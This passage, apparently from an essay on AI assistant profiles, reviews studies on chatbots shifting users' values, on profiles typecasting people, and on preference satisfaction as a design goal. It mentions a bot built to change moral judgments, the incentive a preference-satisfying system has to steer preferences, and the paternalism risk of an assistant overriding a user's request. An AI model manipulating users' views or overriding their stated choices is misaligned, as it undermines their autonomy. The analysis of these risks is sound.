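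In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale towards personal goals such as achievement and away from social ones such as caring for others. In the third round, which involved no AI, the difference almost disappeared. People's opinions of the model didn't predict how far they moved, so users couldn't rely on their own distrust to warn them of its influence.

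Rahman and colleagues didn't compare the models with a human conversation or ten minutes of solitary thought, either of which might have had a similar effect. Their participants were also advising strangers, not describing themselves. But the timing is worrying for profile designers. If an assistant saves "my career comes first" at the end of such a conversation, it could still be booking meetings over family dinners months later, even if the user's change of view would otherwise have faded within an hour.

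The effects of deliberate steering can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to change moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. Repeated use may also shift people's preferences. Participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and the study reports that emotional support from AI shifted preferences even among people who hadn't chosen it.

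A change in someone's views isn't always the result of manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations averaging ten minutes moved people's views by about 0.9 points on one set of policy questions and 1.3 on another, on a scale from 0 to 10. These shifts were associated with those that occur when citizens deliberate together. On the accounts that stress reasons, someone who changes her mind because she has learned something relevant is still governing herself.

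Designers could let the user write a first version of the profile before the interview begins, and have the assistant wait a day before asking her to approve the final one. These steps would not stop a determined manipulator, but they would help keep passing moods out of the profile.

### Typecast by a machine, or by oneself

People also have an interest in not having a machine decide who they are, even if it describes them accurately. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) includes a profile that a chatbot wrote of a participant from their chats and used to guide their conversations. It described someone who "often downplays personal struggles" and whose wish to be good could lead to self-sacrifice. Participants had mixed feelings about how much the chatbot remembered. One appreciated its follow-up questions about work, while another found its memory unsettling.

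In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor, describes how ChatGPT summarised his year from 909 conversations, picked out three themes and drew a still life with a stethoscope and a drum. The portrait's accuracy bothered him less than the fact that he had accepted it without question. He worries that a coherent description "begins to define" the person, who then skips the work of deciding what matters.

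People who write their own profiles do the work of describing themselves, and getting help with it needn't be harmful. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) compares chatbots to diaries because both help people form a story about themselves, but a chatbot also asks questions and offers interpretations. Comparing this kind of help with Blashki's portrait suggests that it matters whether the user helps form the description or only receives it.

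Self-description can also typecast people. If a 15-year-old writes "I'm not a maths person", her assistant may give her simpler explanations for years. She would then get less practice, and the description could become truer than when she wrote it. She may not object. According to self-verification theory, which *Rewriting the Self* (2026) draws on, people want others to see them as they see themselves. If she improved anyway, a system that tracked how she solved problems could detect it before she thought to edit her description.

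At other times, declaration lets people change faster than inference would. Someone who stopped drinking this morning still has ten years of wine purchases on record. She can tell the shop "I don't drink any more" and ask it to treat her as the person she is trying to become. If the shop relied only on her behaviour, she would have to go without drinking for some time first.

Expiry dates would make old entries less likely to hold people back, but they would add to the burden of constantly describing oneself. If a profile has 100 entries and each lasts a year, its owner must answer about two renewal questions a week. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that respondents rated an AI interview as more engaging than a standard survey, yet many said they would rather have the survey next time. Those who had typed their answers were especially likely to say this, while those who had chosen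 to speak strongly preferred the interview.

Some people would rather not describe themselves. A profile gives them more say only if they can leave it blank without the service guessing the answers. Otherwise they have to keep describing themselves just to prevent those guesses.

### If preferences aren't the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this trouble comes from making it an AI system's ultimate goal to satisfy preferences, whether people state them or reveal them by choosing. They argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons. A traveller may prefer trains to planes because she wants to limit pollution. If her assistant stores only "prefers trains", it might book an old diesel service when an electric coach would have suited her better.

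Preferences also change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think people whose preferences change are always discovering what they wanted all along. When someone has learned more or thought harder, a system can try to follow their better-informed preferences. But people can also drift, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. A system that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences could have a reason to influence those preferences. Someone would have to decide how much the person's past, present and future selves each count before a system could average over them.

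They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which society would negotiate. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help her through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, let her values change, and consider other people. It would still learn her preferences, but would use them as information about how to help her. They point out that developers already do something similar, since raters who judge whether a chatbot's reply is helpful or harmless are applying a standard and may not want the reply for themselves.

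*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal, but warns that people with harmful values could write those values into negotiated standards. It proposes minimum requirements that no negotiation could remove. Someone would still have to choose these requirements, and the paper accepts that they would rule out many preferences people actually have.

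Defenders of preferences could also reply that the standards are themselves preferences, since people would agree to them because they want assistants that meet them. That may be true, but a preference about how assistants should behave in general can conflict with a wish for another episode on Wednesday.

A more practical worry is paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, holds that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. An assistant allowed to do this could decide that a user's "real" values require it to ignore her request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include respect for autonomy among the standards, but including it helps only if developers give it enough weight.

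The dispute makes little difference for many everyday declarations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences can work for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade cost against quality. Their criticism matters more for an assistant that someone uses for years.

A good assistant would normally follow an instruction such as Ana's "no war films" because she is entitled to decide how she spends her own evenings. This reason applies even if the instruction doesn't predict what she would enjoy or improve her life.
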